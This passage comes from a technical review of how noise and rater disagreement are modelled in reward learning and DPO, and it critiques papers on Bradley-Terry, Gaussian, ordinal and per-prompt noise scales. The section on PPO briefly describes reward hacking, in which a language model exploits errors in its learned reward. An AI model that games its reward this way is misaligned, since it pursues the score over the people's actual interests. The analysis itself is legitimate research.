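In the simulations, players' true strengths were Gaussian and their wins followed a Cauchy curve, so the logistic model was wrong. Yamasaki varied the number of players from 25 to 400 and the number of matches per pair from 1 to 25, with 1,000 trials in each setting. In many settings, learning the curve improved predictions for pairs that had never met, and in most it improved the ranking. The gains in ranking could be small. With 200 players, 25 matches per pair and 90% of pairs used for training, the average rank correlation rose from 0.795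 to 0.802. Part of the improvement came from predicting ties for close pairs instead of guessing a winner.

Some of these gains arose because the ordinary model overfitted scarce data and produced extreme ratings, which the new curve partly offset. Yamasaki attributes only the gains with many players or many matches to correcting the wrong curve. One round of refitting was usually enough, and too many made predictions worse. The method also improved rankings in most tests on football, baseball and tennis results, where nobody knows the true curve.

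The data don't determine a learned curve beyond the largest observed gap. Yamasaki's curve is flat there, so it predicts the same win rate for every larger gap. If the stronger player won every match in the top group, that rate is 100%. Kallus avoids the problem by assuming that gaps are bounded and that the reference policy gives every possible response at least some fixed probability. A developer who learns the curve still has to assume the shape of its tail for dangerous answers that raters almost never see.

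### Rewards that only need the right order

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n sampling, which they use in their experiments, but not for training with a KL penalty or budget.

Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry model is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison without seeing the other response. Each comparison provides two training examples, the winner and the loser. The reward is the predicted log odds of winning. A better response is more likely to beat a randomly chosen opponent whatever the noise curve is, so with enough data the classifier should rank the responses to a prompt correctly without assuming a logistic curve.

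Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs. They used six language models and two datasets of prompts from Anthropic about helpfulness and harmlessness, and they treated public reward models as the true reward. A simulated rater labeled each pair correctly with probability σ(gap/s), and six values of s between 0.1 and 2 produced error rates from about 5% to 38%. They then used the learned reward to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt.

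With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry models did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. As errors increased, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook the Bradley-Terry models. At s = 1, where 28% to 30% of labels were wrong, the classifiers also did better with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons.

These results don't show the harm from assuming a wrong noise curve, because the simulated noise was always logistic, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Changing s only rescales the reward that the model would learn from unlimited votes, and best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on scale. The Bradley-Terry model's disadvantage at high noise must therefore come from how well it learns from limited data, so a correct noise assumption doesn't guarantee the best reward model when votes are limited. Every run used the same default settings, and tuning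 them might move the crossover point.

Sun and colleagues also let the simulated rater compare responses to different prompts, which improved the learned rewards, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Larger reward gaps between responses mean fewer wrong labels. If rewards on a prompt are Gaussian with a standard deviation of s, about 67% of labels are correct, compared with about 78% for a standard deviation of 2s. However, the simulated rater only has to subtract two scores. A person asked whether a poem is better than an answer about taxes might choose much more randomly, which would cancel the benefit.

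### When the simulated person isn't just noisy

In all these experiments, the votes favor the better option on average. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, instead simulated people who err systematically, for example because they are short-sighted, too optimistic or convinced that they control random events. The researchers then inferred each simulated person's reward from their actions, using either the correct model of the bias or the usual Boltzmann model, which allows only for random errors.

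The main tests used 20 random environments with 10 states and two actions each. The reward had 64 possible values, and Bayes' rule gave the exact probability of each value after up to 30 observed actions. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did, and could make it worse than ignoring the behavior. If all 64 values are equally likely at first, ignoring the behavior gives the true reward a probability of 1.6%. Using a wrong model can push that probability much lower by giving a different reward a high probability. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

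This seems to conflict with the experiments by Hong and colleagues, where small errors in the human model caused only small errors in the reward. But Chan and colleagues' biased people often behave very differently from the Boltzmann model. When they assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, they often still inferred the reward much better than with the Boltzmann model.

They also found that random errors can help us infer rewards. If one option is worth θ > 0 and the other nothing, a perfectly rational person always picks the first, and we learn only that θ is positive. Someone with logistic noise picks it with probability σ(θ/s), so we can estimate θ from how often they pick it if we know the noise scale s.

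Chan and colleagues studied people acting over many steps, and most of the biases they examined concern planning, so the results don't transfer directly to comparisons of two finished responses. The closest equivalent to a planning bias might be a rater who reads only the first paragraph of each response. A reward model trained on that rater's votes would learn to give high scores to good openings, whichever noise curve the developer assumed.

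## Evidence from human rating data: how noise varies between raters and prompts

We can test whether the equal-noise assumption holds for people who label AI outputs only with datasets that record who cast each vote, how strongly they felt, or how several people judged the same pair.

### Calibrating raters one at a time

PRISM, the source of the earlier example about South Africa's president, identifies its raters. About 1,500 people from 75 countries scored responses from 0 to 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained one reward model on their pooled preferences and then related each person's scores to it:

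score = αⱼ · r + βⱼ + error

The offset βⱼ is the score that rater j gives a response with zero reward. The slope αⱼ is the number of points that rater's score rises by for each unit of reward. Some raters scored as few as six responses, so the method pulls each rater's slope and offset toward the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the sampling variance of that estimate.

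Among 1,394 raters, the offsets had a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the slopes had a standard deviation of about 5 points per unit of reward. In five-fold cross-validation, the root-mean-square error on held-out scores was 25.5 points with a single line for everyone and 23.3 points with individual lines, an improvement of 8.6% (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%). The improvement fell to 5.9% when Raj held out whole conversations. Individual lines also reduced the error by 9.7% on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of AI responses.

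These results show that people use the rating scale differently, but they show little about noise in comparisons. Adjusting the offsets alone gave a 7.5% improvement, and including the slopes added about one percentage point. When one rater compares two responses, the offset cancels and a positive slope doesn't change their order. The share of pairs ranked correctly was 68.3% with or without individual slopes and offsets.

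The logistic loss on held-out pairs improved by 5.7% on average, though hardly at all for the median pair. Raj attributes this to a few raters with unusual offsets. But if the same rater scored both responses in a pair, the improvement has to come from the slopes.

A rater's slope doesn't directly measure their noise scale. Someone who spreads their scores over twice as many points, with errors twice as large, has double the slope but chooses just as consistently between two responses. A low slope can also mean that the rater wants something other than what the pooled reward model learned. Raj concludes that the variation in slopes comes mostly from differences in values, and estimates that this variation is 15.6 times as large as rating noise would explain. The finding that raters differ therefore holds even though slopes confound scale with taste, but it doesn't show how much more randomly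 some raters choose than others.

### Noise as a function of who is rating

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model the noise directly. They turned the scores of PRISM's 1,500 raters into 42,306 comparisons and assumed that

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(a(x) · (r₁ − r₂))

where a(x), which they call rationality, is the inverse of the noise scale. It is a weighted sum of the rater's characteristics x, such as age, education, location and familiarity with language models. They fix one weight in advance, which sets the unit of reward. The loss is convex in the reward parameters and in the rationality weights separately, but not in both together, so the algorithm updates them in turn.

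| Characteristic, relative to a baseline group | Difference in a | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent in English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

If a is 1 in the baseline group, raters aged 55 to 64 have a noise scale 22% smaller than that group's. On a pair where the baseline group splits 75 to 25, these raters would split about 80 to 20.

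The intervals look too narrow. When a is near 1, one vote provides at most 0.44 units of Fisher information about it, at a reward gap of 2.4. Even if all 42,306 votes were used to estimate a single weight, its interval could be no narrower than about ±0.014, but every interval in the table is narrower than that. The votes also aren't independent, since each rater contributed about 28 on average, which should widen the intervals further.

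A bigger problem is that the model gives everyone the same reward function. A group whose values differ from the pooled reward will agree with it less often, and the model can account for this only by assigning the group lower rationality. Hess and Rose describe this confounding. Older raters may choose more consistently, or the shared reward may suit them better. Raj, using the same dataset, found that six demographic characteristics explained almost none of the variation in slopes. Slopes and rationality aren't the same quantity, but Raj's result is another reason not to treat the weights as measurements of noise.

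Liu, Lu and Sun also compute confidence intervals for reward gaps. In one example, they compare two answers to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe. The first gives a recipe for a Bloody Maria, which has tequila instead of vodka, and the second drifts into unrelated messages. The estimated gap is 1.55, with an interval of 0.38 to 2.71, so they count the first answer as significantly better. For two film reviews, the gap is 0.02, with an interval of −1.14 to 1.18. They treat the errors in the two rewards as independent because the answers come from different language models. But both rewards use the same fitted parameters, so some of the error should cancel in the gap.

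### Raters whose judgment shifts

The same person may also judge differently after hours of reading distressing material. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to look for such shifts. It presents a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no rater data.

If fatigue only made people choose more randomly, it would increase the noise scale s and shrink the learned reward gaps. The concern here is that it could also shift choices in one direction, for example by leading strained raters to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose 20% of votes come from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for validating answers by 15 percentage points. Overall support for those answers then rises by 3 points, however many votes developers collect.

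A rise from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the logistic reward gap. At a KL coefficient of λ = 0.1, this multiplies the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3. The same 3-point rise from 95% to 98% adds 0.95 to the gap, because the logistic curve is flatter there, and multiplies the odds by about 13,000. A small shift could therefore matter a lot, but nobody has measured its size.

Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

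The planned pilot wouldn't measure the shift either, because it examines the emotional style of three versions of one language model, Tulu 3 8B. A direct test would require tracking individual raters over time and recording what they had been reading, but companies keep the necessary data private.

### When raters disagree strongly

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for disagreement in two public datasets where several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and its raters marked preferences as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five people. Its raters scored each response separately, so the researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response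 was better, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. In HelpSteer2, 24% of pairs met this definition.

Noise alone could produce splits this often. If three raters each pick the better response 90% of the time, they disagree on 27% of pairs. Excluding weak preferences makes noise a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because one strong preference is enough to keep a split pair in the count. The 24% is still a reliable measure of how often votes conflict, whatever the cause.

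We could tell whether raters disagree because they choose at random or because they have different values by showing the same pair to the same people again some weeks later. Raters who chose at random would often change their votes, while raters with different values would mostly repeat them. This is close to Thurstone's original procedure with a single observer.

### What a logistic model does with a split vote

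A reward model trained on pooled votes cannot represent strong disagreement. If half the raters strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the fitted reward gap between them is zero, just as it would be if every rater were indifferent. The reward omits most of what distinguishes these two cases, including how much each side would lose.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, derive the compromise that standard preference learning produces when there is "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is absent from the training data, such as the rater's identity or goals. It ranks responses by their Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the totals decide the order.

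As in the earlier example with pair-dependent noise, the fitted rewards reproduce each response's total win rate if every pair receives equally many votes. The rewards therefore rank responses by total win rate, which is equivalent to ranking them by Borda count.

Suppose that three of five raters rank the responses A, B, C, the other two rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes a mistake. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. But B's two win rates add up to 140% and A's to only 120%, because everyone prefers B to C, so the fitted reward is 0.31 higher for B than for A. The model therefore predicts that B will beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of raters prefer B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, describes such reversals as a known weakness of Borda counting that reward models inherit.

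If raters are split equally among the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The best-fitting rewards for this cycle are all equal. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* shows that a more detailed internal representation of the responses can expose more of these conflicts, because it separates responses in a cycle that the network would otherwise treat as interchangeable. In the paper's experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest with a representation of intermediate size.

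Borda counting also limits the influence of people who care a great deal. Siththaranjan and colleagues write the two ways of aggregating preferences as averages over hidden contexts:

expected utility: average of u(response)

Borda count: average of F_u(u(response))

Here F_u(u) is the share of responses with utility lower than u in that context. If utilities are roughly normal, F_u is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, so very high and very low utilities count for less. In the paper's example, low-income students care a lot about hearing of Pell Grants (US federal aid for college), but they are a minority, and preference learning gives their interest too little weight.

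Suppose, for example, that 80% of students prefer an answer without the grant information by 1 unit of utility, 20% prefer an answer with it by 10 units, and everyone has logistic noise with s = 1. Including the information raises average utility by 1.2, but the answer that includes it gets only 41.5% of the votes, and its fitted reward is 0.34 lower than the other answer's. Raising the minority's preference from 10 units to 100 would barely change the vote share or the fitted reward, because they already choose the answer with the information nearly every time.

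If every student were ten times noisier, the answer with the grant information would win 52.6% of the votes. When gaps are small relative to the noise, the link function is nearly linear, so the pooled votes roughly follow average utility. As in the simulations by Chan and colleagues, random errors carry information about the strength of preferences. The effect of pooling therefore depends on how noisy the raters are, which we can't tell from the pooled votes.

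As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train the reward model to output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution can alert developers to hidden context, but they still can't tell from comparisons alone whether the width comes from disagreement or from inconsistency. The Borda result holds whether the split comes from raters' values or from some other hidden influence on their choices.

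### Asking how much better

Strength labels preserve some information that binary votes discard, such as whether an even split comes from indifference or strong disagreement. Suppose raters say "much better" when they perceive a difference of at least 2. If every rater is indifferent and has logistic noise with s = 1, about 12% will call A much better and another 12% will call B much better. If half the raters favor A by 5 and the other half favor B by 5, these shares rise to about 48% each. Binary votes would split evenly in both cases.

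Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fit such labels with an ordered logit model. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven labels, from −3 for "significantly worse" to 3 for "significantly better". Six thresholds ζ divide the line of possible reward gaps into seven intervals, and the probability of a label at or below a given level is

P(label at or below the level) = σ(ζ − gap)

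where ζ is the threshold just above that level. Subtracting the value for the next level down gives the probability of one particular label. Training adjusts the reward network and the thresholds together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In the symmetric version, "better" and "worse" have mirror-image thresholds, which leaves three to learn.

The paper proves that if this model puts every training pair in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Both then grow without limit, so the data can't set their scale. The training loss therefore includes a penalty on the squared thresholds, which also influences the scale of the learned rewards.

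The symmetric version had the highest overall score in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, training dataset and benchmark, against five alternatives that included two other versions of the same method. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with other methods, with thresholds fitted afterward, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. These gains in prediction don't depend on why raters chose a label, so they hold despite the confounding.

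Afsharrad and colleagues also report that when their ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, the average gap in reward was 0.50, compared with 3.83 for a standard logistic reward model. They describe this as an 87% drop in the severity of errors. But part of the drop may come from a difference in scale, because the two models needn't share one and the penalty on thresholds tends to shrink the scale of theirs. Dividing each model's wrong gaps by its typical correct gap would give a fairer comparison. The ordinal model also made 35% fewer errors (282 instead of 433), which doesn't depend on scale.

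In principle, the spread of labels on a pair could reveal that pair's noise scale relative to the distance between thresholds, much as two quality thresholds did earlier. Afsharrad and colleagues assume the same noise for every pair, but letting it vary between pairs wouldn't separate noise from disagreement. In the example above, indifferent raters with a noise scale of about 21 would be expected to give the same share of "much better" labels as the divided raters.

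In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling raters in advance that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the response. The loss then counts each such label as three-quarters of a vote for that response and a quarter of a vote for the other. If every rater calls response A slightly better, the fitted reward gap is log 3, or about 1.10, whereas unanimous binary votes would push it toward infinity.

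The key assumption is that the labels average out to the true share of people who prefer A. Under this assumption, finer labels have the same expected loss as binary ones but less random variation, so a reward model should learn more from the same number of pairs. The assumption fails if raters use "slightly better" in its ordinary sense. If everyone finds A slightly better, 100% of people prefer it, but the label is still 75%. The proposed instruction avoids this only if raters are good at guessing how other people would vote.

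Developers often discard much of this information. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, then treated the top two as equal and dropped the comparisons at the other two.

### Raters who judge regret

Votes can also look noisy because developers are wrong about what raters are judging. When raters compare clips of an agent's behavior, developers usually assume that they prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that raters respond instead to regret, which is how far the behavior falls short of the best the agent could have done.

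*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up paper, gives an example of two clips that both have a total reward of −2, one of which has a regret of 4. If the other had no regret, a logistic model based on regret with s = 1 would predict that 98% of raters prefer the clip without regret, while one based on summed reward would predict an even split. If raters do judge by regret, they would also split evenly between two clips with equal regret but different summed rewards, and a developer who assumed they judge by summed reward would mistake that split for noise.

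Knox and colleagues collected human preferences and found that the regret model predicted them better than the summed-reward model and led to policies that matched people's interests more closely. They also proved that unlimited preferences based on regret identify a reward function equivalent to the true one, whereas preferences based on summed reward fail to do so in several settings. Their result on human preferences largely avoids confounding noise scale with taste, because a summed-reward model predicts no preference between two clips with equal sums at any noise scale.

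The two models make identical predictions when a rater compares two complete responses to the same prompt. Each response's regret is the best possible reward for that prompt minus the response's own reward, so the best possible reward cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. The choice of model matters when raters judge part of a longer process, such as a few steps by an AI agent or one turn of a conversation. A rater may then prefer the agent that has earned less reward so far but is better placed to finish the task.

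## Training language models with a different noise model

Researchers can't determine from rating data how raters err. They instead judge a noise assumption by whether training with it produces a better language model than training that assumes equal logistic noise.

### A reward model that also predicts variance

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives the reward model two outputs instead of one. The first is the mean reward r of a response. The second is its variance s², which passes through the function log(1 + eᵛ) so that it stays positive. Both outputs read the same internal features of a Llama model. Training minimizes

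comparison loss + w · threshold loss

The comparison loss comes from the Gaussian choice probability and keeps split votes, so if four of five raters prefer a response, it gets 0.8 of a vote and its rival gets 0.2. The threshold loss uses the two quality thresholds described earlier, which sort responses into "bad", "normal" and "good" with probabilities 1 − q₁, q₁ − q₂ and q₂. This loss is the negative log of the probability given to the actual label. The weight w is 0.1 in the language-model experiments.

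In the simulations mentioned earlier, each prompt and response was a list of ten random numbers, and each response had its own standard deviation between 0.01 and 3. Five simulated raters voted on each pair (the implementation notes give ten). Over 20 random seeds, the model with thresholds predicted votes better than both a logistic model and a Gaussian model without thresholds. But the simulated noise was Gaussian and varied by response, as the model with thresholds assumes.

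The paper then used four real datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The ten "raters" in PersonalLLM are reward models. Quality labels for the thresholds came from a Skywork reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models. The bottom quarter of scores counted as bad and the top quarter as good. The table shows how often the trained reward models picked the better response on the RewardBench benchmark. The last column gives the range over the three label sources, and 1B and 8B are the sizes of the Llama models in billions of parameters.

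| Model and training data | Logistic | Gaussian | Gaussian with thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| 1B, HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| 1B, HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
| 1B, PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |

Without thresholds, the Gaussian model beats the logistic one in three rows and loses in three. The paper reports that Evan Frick's 2025 Berkeley thesis, *Reward Modeling for Human Preferences*, also found that a Gaussian model performed about as well as Bradley-Terry. The paper attributes this to a lack of identification, because the estimated means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without thresholds, and adding thresholds weakened the correlation. A simpler reason to expect a tie is that the Gaussian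 model predicts that response 1 wins whenever r₁ is larger than r₂, whatever the variances, so a variance output can improve accuracy only indirectly, by helping training find better means.

The thresholds clearly help, but the labels behind them contain a lot of new information. The Skywork model scores 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every model in the table, and the logistic models weren't trained on its labels. The gains may come from imitating a stronger model. Imitation can't explain all of them, because the 8B model trained on MultiPref with labels from the smaller DeepSeek judge reached 83.1%, while the judge itself scores only 81.7%. But a logistic model given the same labels might have improved just as much. The paper doesn't include the natural control, an ordered logit with equal noise for every response. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the thresholds raised the 8B models' accuracy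 over the logistic model by at most 1.4 percentage points.

### Using the Gaussian rewards

The same paper used 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to steer Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, stood in for the true reward. In best-of-n sampling with up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, the threshold models picked the best responses. The plain Gaussian model, the logistic model and a logistic model trained on majority votes performed about equally well.

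When the language model was trained with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the true reward kept rising or held steady with the threshold models, but soon fell with the plain Gaussian model and the majority-vote logistic model. The paper plots these results but gives no numerical scores, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

It attributes the decline to reward hacking, in which the language model exploits errors in the learned reward. Reward scale may also have contributed. The paper lists one KL coefficient, 0.02, for all the PPO runs, and shows that training on majority votes spreads the rewards further apart than training on vote shares. With the same KL penalty, a wider spread moves the language model further from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling wouldn't reveal this effect. Tuning the coefficient separately for each reward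 model would show how much of the decline remains.

In one of the paper's tests the noise model did affect best-of-n sampling. Instead of the mean reward, the system ranked responses by a quantile of the predicted distribution:

r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s

At q = 10%, this is r − 1.28s. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −0.56, below a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 0.36. Lower quantiles led to higher true reward. The paper concludes that penalizing uncertainty makes selection more reliable. The penalty could help even if s doesn't measure disagreement between raters, since a network could also predict a high variance for responses whose quality it predicts poorly.

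### Two places for a prompt's noise scale

Khorasani and colleagues leave the logistic curve alone and let the noise scale vary between prompts. As described earlier, they turn strength labels into margins, so that the preferred response should win by m = 1, 2 or 3. Their method is a form of DPO, and the reward gap g is 0.05 times the log-ratio difference Δ. The prompt's scale s can enter the logistic curve's input in two ways:

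advantage-only: g/s − m

whole-residual: (g − m)/s

The first is positive when g exceeds m · s, and the second is positive when g exceeds m. Suppose a rater calls a response "better", which gives a margin of 2. In the advantage-only version, the gap must exceed 4 on a prompt with s = 2 and 1 on a prompt with s = ½. In the whole-residual version, it must exceed 2 on both. The choice depends on whether raters use "better" to mean a difference that is large relative to the noise on that prompt or a fixed amount of reward.

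In the whole-residual version, s instead changes how strongly training pushes the gap toward the margin. When the gap is 1 below the margin, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 1.76 at s = ½ and 0.31 at s = 2.

The researchers estimate the scales in a separate stage. They divide the training prompts into five groups and train five pilot models, each on four of the groups, using margins and assuming equal noise. Each pilot computes the reward gaps for the group it wasn't trained on. A small network learns from the pooled gaps to predict the scale s. It takes as input 64 numbers that summarize the prompt and, in some runs, also takes the prompt's subject area. The researchers then freeze this network and use its predictions to train the final model.

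The scale s falls when a pilot's gap exceeds the margin and rises when the gap falls short. So s grows on prompts where the pilots did badly, whether because the raters were noisy, the task was hard or the pilots had learned too little. An earlier version learned the scale and the policy together, without fixing the average scale. Most gaps fell short of their margins, and the scale rose close to its upper limit of 2 on nearly every prompt, with a mean of 1.99. That version showed no clear improvement over a constant scale. Fixing the geometric mean at 1 prevents the scale from rising on nearly every prompt, because it can rise on some only if it falls on others.

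Afsharrad and colleagues object more generally to margins and scaling factors in logistic losses, which they call ad hoc because they aren't based on a model of how raters choose a strength label. Khorasani and colleagues accept that their losses aren't the likelihood of the labels, which makes it harder to interpret s as noise.

### Separating the scale from margins and length

Their best method combines the whole-residual version with length normalization, which divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. They used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, then used a Skywork reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The new model won 68.00% of the time on 400 prompts and 65.31% on another 800, counting each tie as half a win. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, GPT-4.1 compared each model's answers with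 GPT-4-Turbo's. The length-corrected win rates were 21.62% for the new method and 16.39% for DPO.

The method makes three changes to DPO at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the noise scale. The paper's control runs help separate the effects of the three changes.

| Changes to DPO (8B model) | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
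| None | 50.00% | 50.00% | 16.39% |
| Margins | 58.13% | 54.75% | 15.72% |
| Margins and noise scale | 59.38% | 55.81% | 16.98% |
| Margins and length normalization | 62.00% | 56.56% | 17.83% |
| All three | 68.00% | 65.31% | 21.62% |

On the 800 prompts, the noise scale adds about 1 percentage point without length normalization and almost 9 with it. When the Skywork model compared the last two methods, the one with the learned scale won 57.69% of the time (95% interval 54.31% to 61.00%). The scale seems to help, mainly when combined with length normalization, which fits the earlier proof that differences in response length can distort the fitted scale. However, the scale in the third row comes from 1B pilots and the scale in the last row from 8B pilots, so the two rows differ in more than length normalization.

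In the 1B model, the scale raised the win rate on the 800 prompts from 50.62% to 55.88% even without length normalization. The advantage-only version did about as well, at 56.94%. In the 8B model, the advantage-only version reached only 53.31%, less than margins alone, so these experiments don't show whether strength labels measure reward or reward relative to noise.

Each figure comes from a single training run, and the intervals reflect only the choice of test prompts. The researchers picked the full 8B method after seeing its results on the 400 prompts, so the 800 prompts are a fairer test.

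### Does the learned scale measure noise?

One of the paper's side experiments suggests that a scale can be useful without measuring noise. Khorasani and colleagues trained another network to predict how much annotators' labels differed on each comparison and converted its predictions into scales. On held-out prompts, the predictions had a correlation of only 0.015 with the actual spread of labels. Yet a 1B model trained with these scales beat DPO 54.44% of the time on the 800 prompts, and 55.13% with a different random seed. These scales provided most of the improvement over margins alone.

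The data may have contained little disagreement to learn from. The researchers hid one annotator's vote at a time in 2,559 HelpSteer3 pairs. When the other annotators agreed on the better response, the hidden vote matched theirs at least 96% of the time. The researchers' counts imply that annotators split over which response was better on at most about 8% of the pairs.

The improvement may also come from the way a learned scale changes each prompt's weight in training. The gradient contains a factor of 1/s, so a prompt with s = ½ gets four times the weight of a prompt with s = 2 when both are at their margins. Developers could test this by shuffling the learned scales among the prompts, or by multiplying each loss by s, which cancels the factor. Khorasani and colleagues mention a 2024 method, Ada-DPO, that multiplies the loss this way. In one dialogue experiment, it won 56.00% of comparisons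 with a reference model, against 53.38% for DPO. This is weak evidence that a varying scale can still help without the 1/s factor.

They also ran MixDPO, which treats the noise scale as random and averages the choice probability over a lognormal distribution. It won 48.06% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts, so allowing for unequal noise doesn't automatically produce a better model. The researchers didn't tune the competing methods exhaustively, which may have put MixDPO at a disadvantage.

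### β also changes the size of training steps

The simplest way to change the assumed noise in DPO is to change β, which equals the KL penalty λ divided by the noise scale. Many developers already try several values. Kruzhilov shows why the results are hard to interpret. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has magnitude

β · σ(−βΔ)

Δ is zero at the start of training, so this equals β/2. A developer who halves β to assume twice as much noise also halves the size of the first training steps. In Kruzhilov's runs, the initial gradient divided by β stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

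Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on HelpSteer3 at a fixed learning rate. At β = 0.0005, the model barely moved from its starting point. The KL divergence reached 0.83 per token at β = 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01. If training ran until the loss stopped falling, a smaller β would always move the model further, because the same agreement rate would require a larger Δ.

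To explain the peak, Kruzhilov assumes that training effectively stops once the gradient drops below some tolerance t. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to t and solving for Δ gives

Δ = (1/β) · log(β/t − 1)

If β is 2t or less, the gradient is below the tolerance from the start and the policy never moves. Δ is largest when β is about 4.6t and shrinks as β increases further. Kruzhilov estimated t at roughly 0.0006 from a finer sweep, so the policy would not move at β = 0.0005 or 0.001. With this t, the formula predicts that Δ is about 1.5 times as large at β = 0.002 as at β = 0.01, whereas training to convergence would make it five times as large. Because t was estimated from the same sweep, the formula mostly describes the peak rather than predicting it.

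These runs used plain gradient descent, in which a smaller gradient means a smaller step. Most developers use AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running measure of its recent size and so cancels a constant factor such as β. Kruzhilov calculates that this cancellation works well for the usual values of β, between 0.01 and 0.2, and fails only for values around 0.00001 or less early in his runs. His warning about step size therefore applies to few ordinary training runs. The warning matters more when the scale varies by prompt, because AdamW adjusts the overall step but not the relative weights of prompts within a batch.

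Developers can't use validation loss to find the right noise scale β either, because the loss depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, one with β = 0.01 and the other with β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but one had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their win rates on AlpacaEval differed by about 14 percentage points.

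As a remedy, Kruzhilov divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant:

(1/β) · log((1 + e^(−βΔ))/2)

The best policy stays the same, but the gradient is now σ(−βΔ), which starts at ½ for every β. When the learning rates matched, eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 showed no significant difference between the old and new losses on two benchmarks. The new loss makes sweeps over β easier to interpret, but Kruzhilov doesn't claim that it trains better models.

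Even with this loss, β still combines the noise scale with the KL penalty, so a sweep over β doesn't test the noise assumption. Using a single β also fixes the shape of the noise curve and assumes equal noise on every prompt.

### No direct test of the logistic and normal curves

None of these papers compares language models trained on the same votes with only the curve changed from logistic to normal. The Gaussian reward models change the curve but also add a variance for each response. Kruzhilov proves that the normal curve ties β to step size in the same way, but all his training runs use the logistic. Kallus's test with Qwen3 varies the noise of simulated raters instead. A direct comparison at this scale may not have been published.

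A fair comparison would need to put both rewards in the same units, for instance by stretching the normal curve to match the logistic at 75% agreement, as before. Mistaken votes would still affect training differently under the two curves. Suppose the learned gap is 6 and a rater picks the worse response. The gradient from that vote has magnitude 1.0 under the logistic curve and 2.4 under the stretched normal curve. At larger gaps, it stays near 1 under the logistic but keeps growing under the normal curve. If the logistic model performed better, it could be because it tolerates mislabeled pairs better, even if the normal curve described careful raters more accurately.

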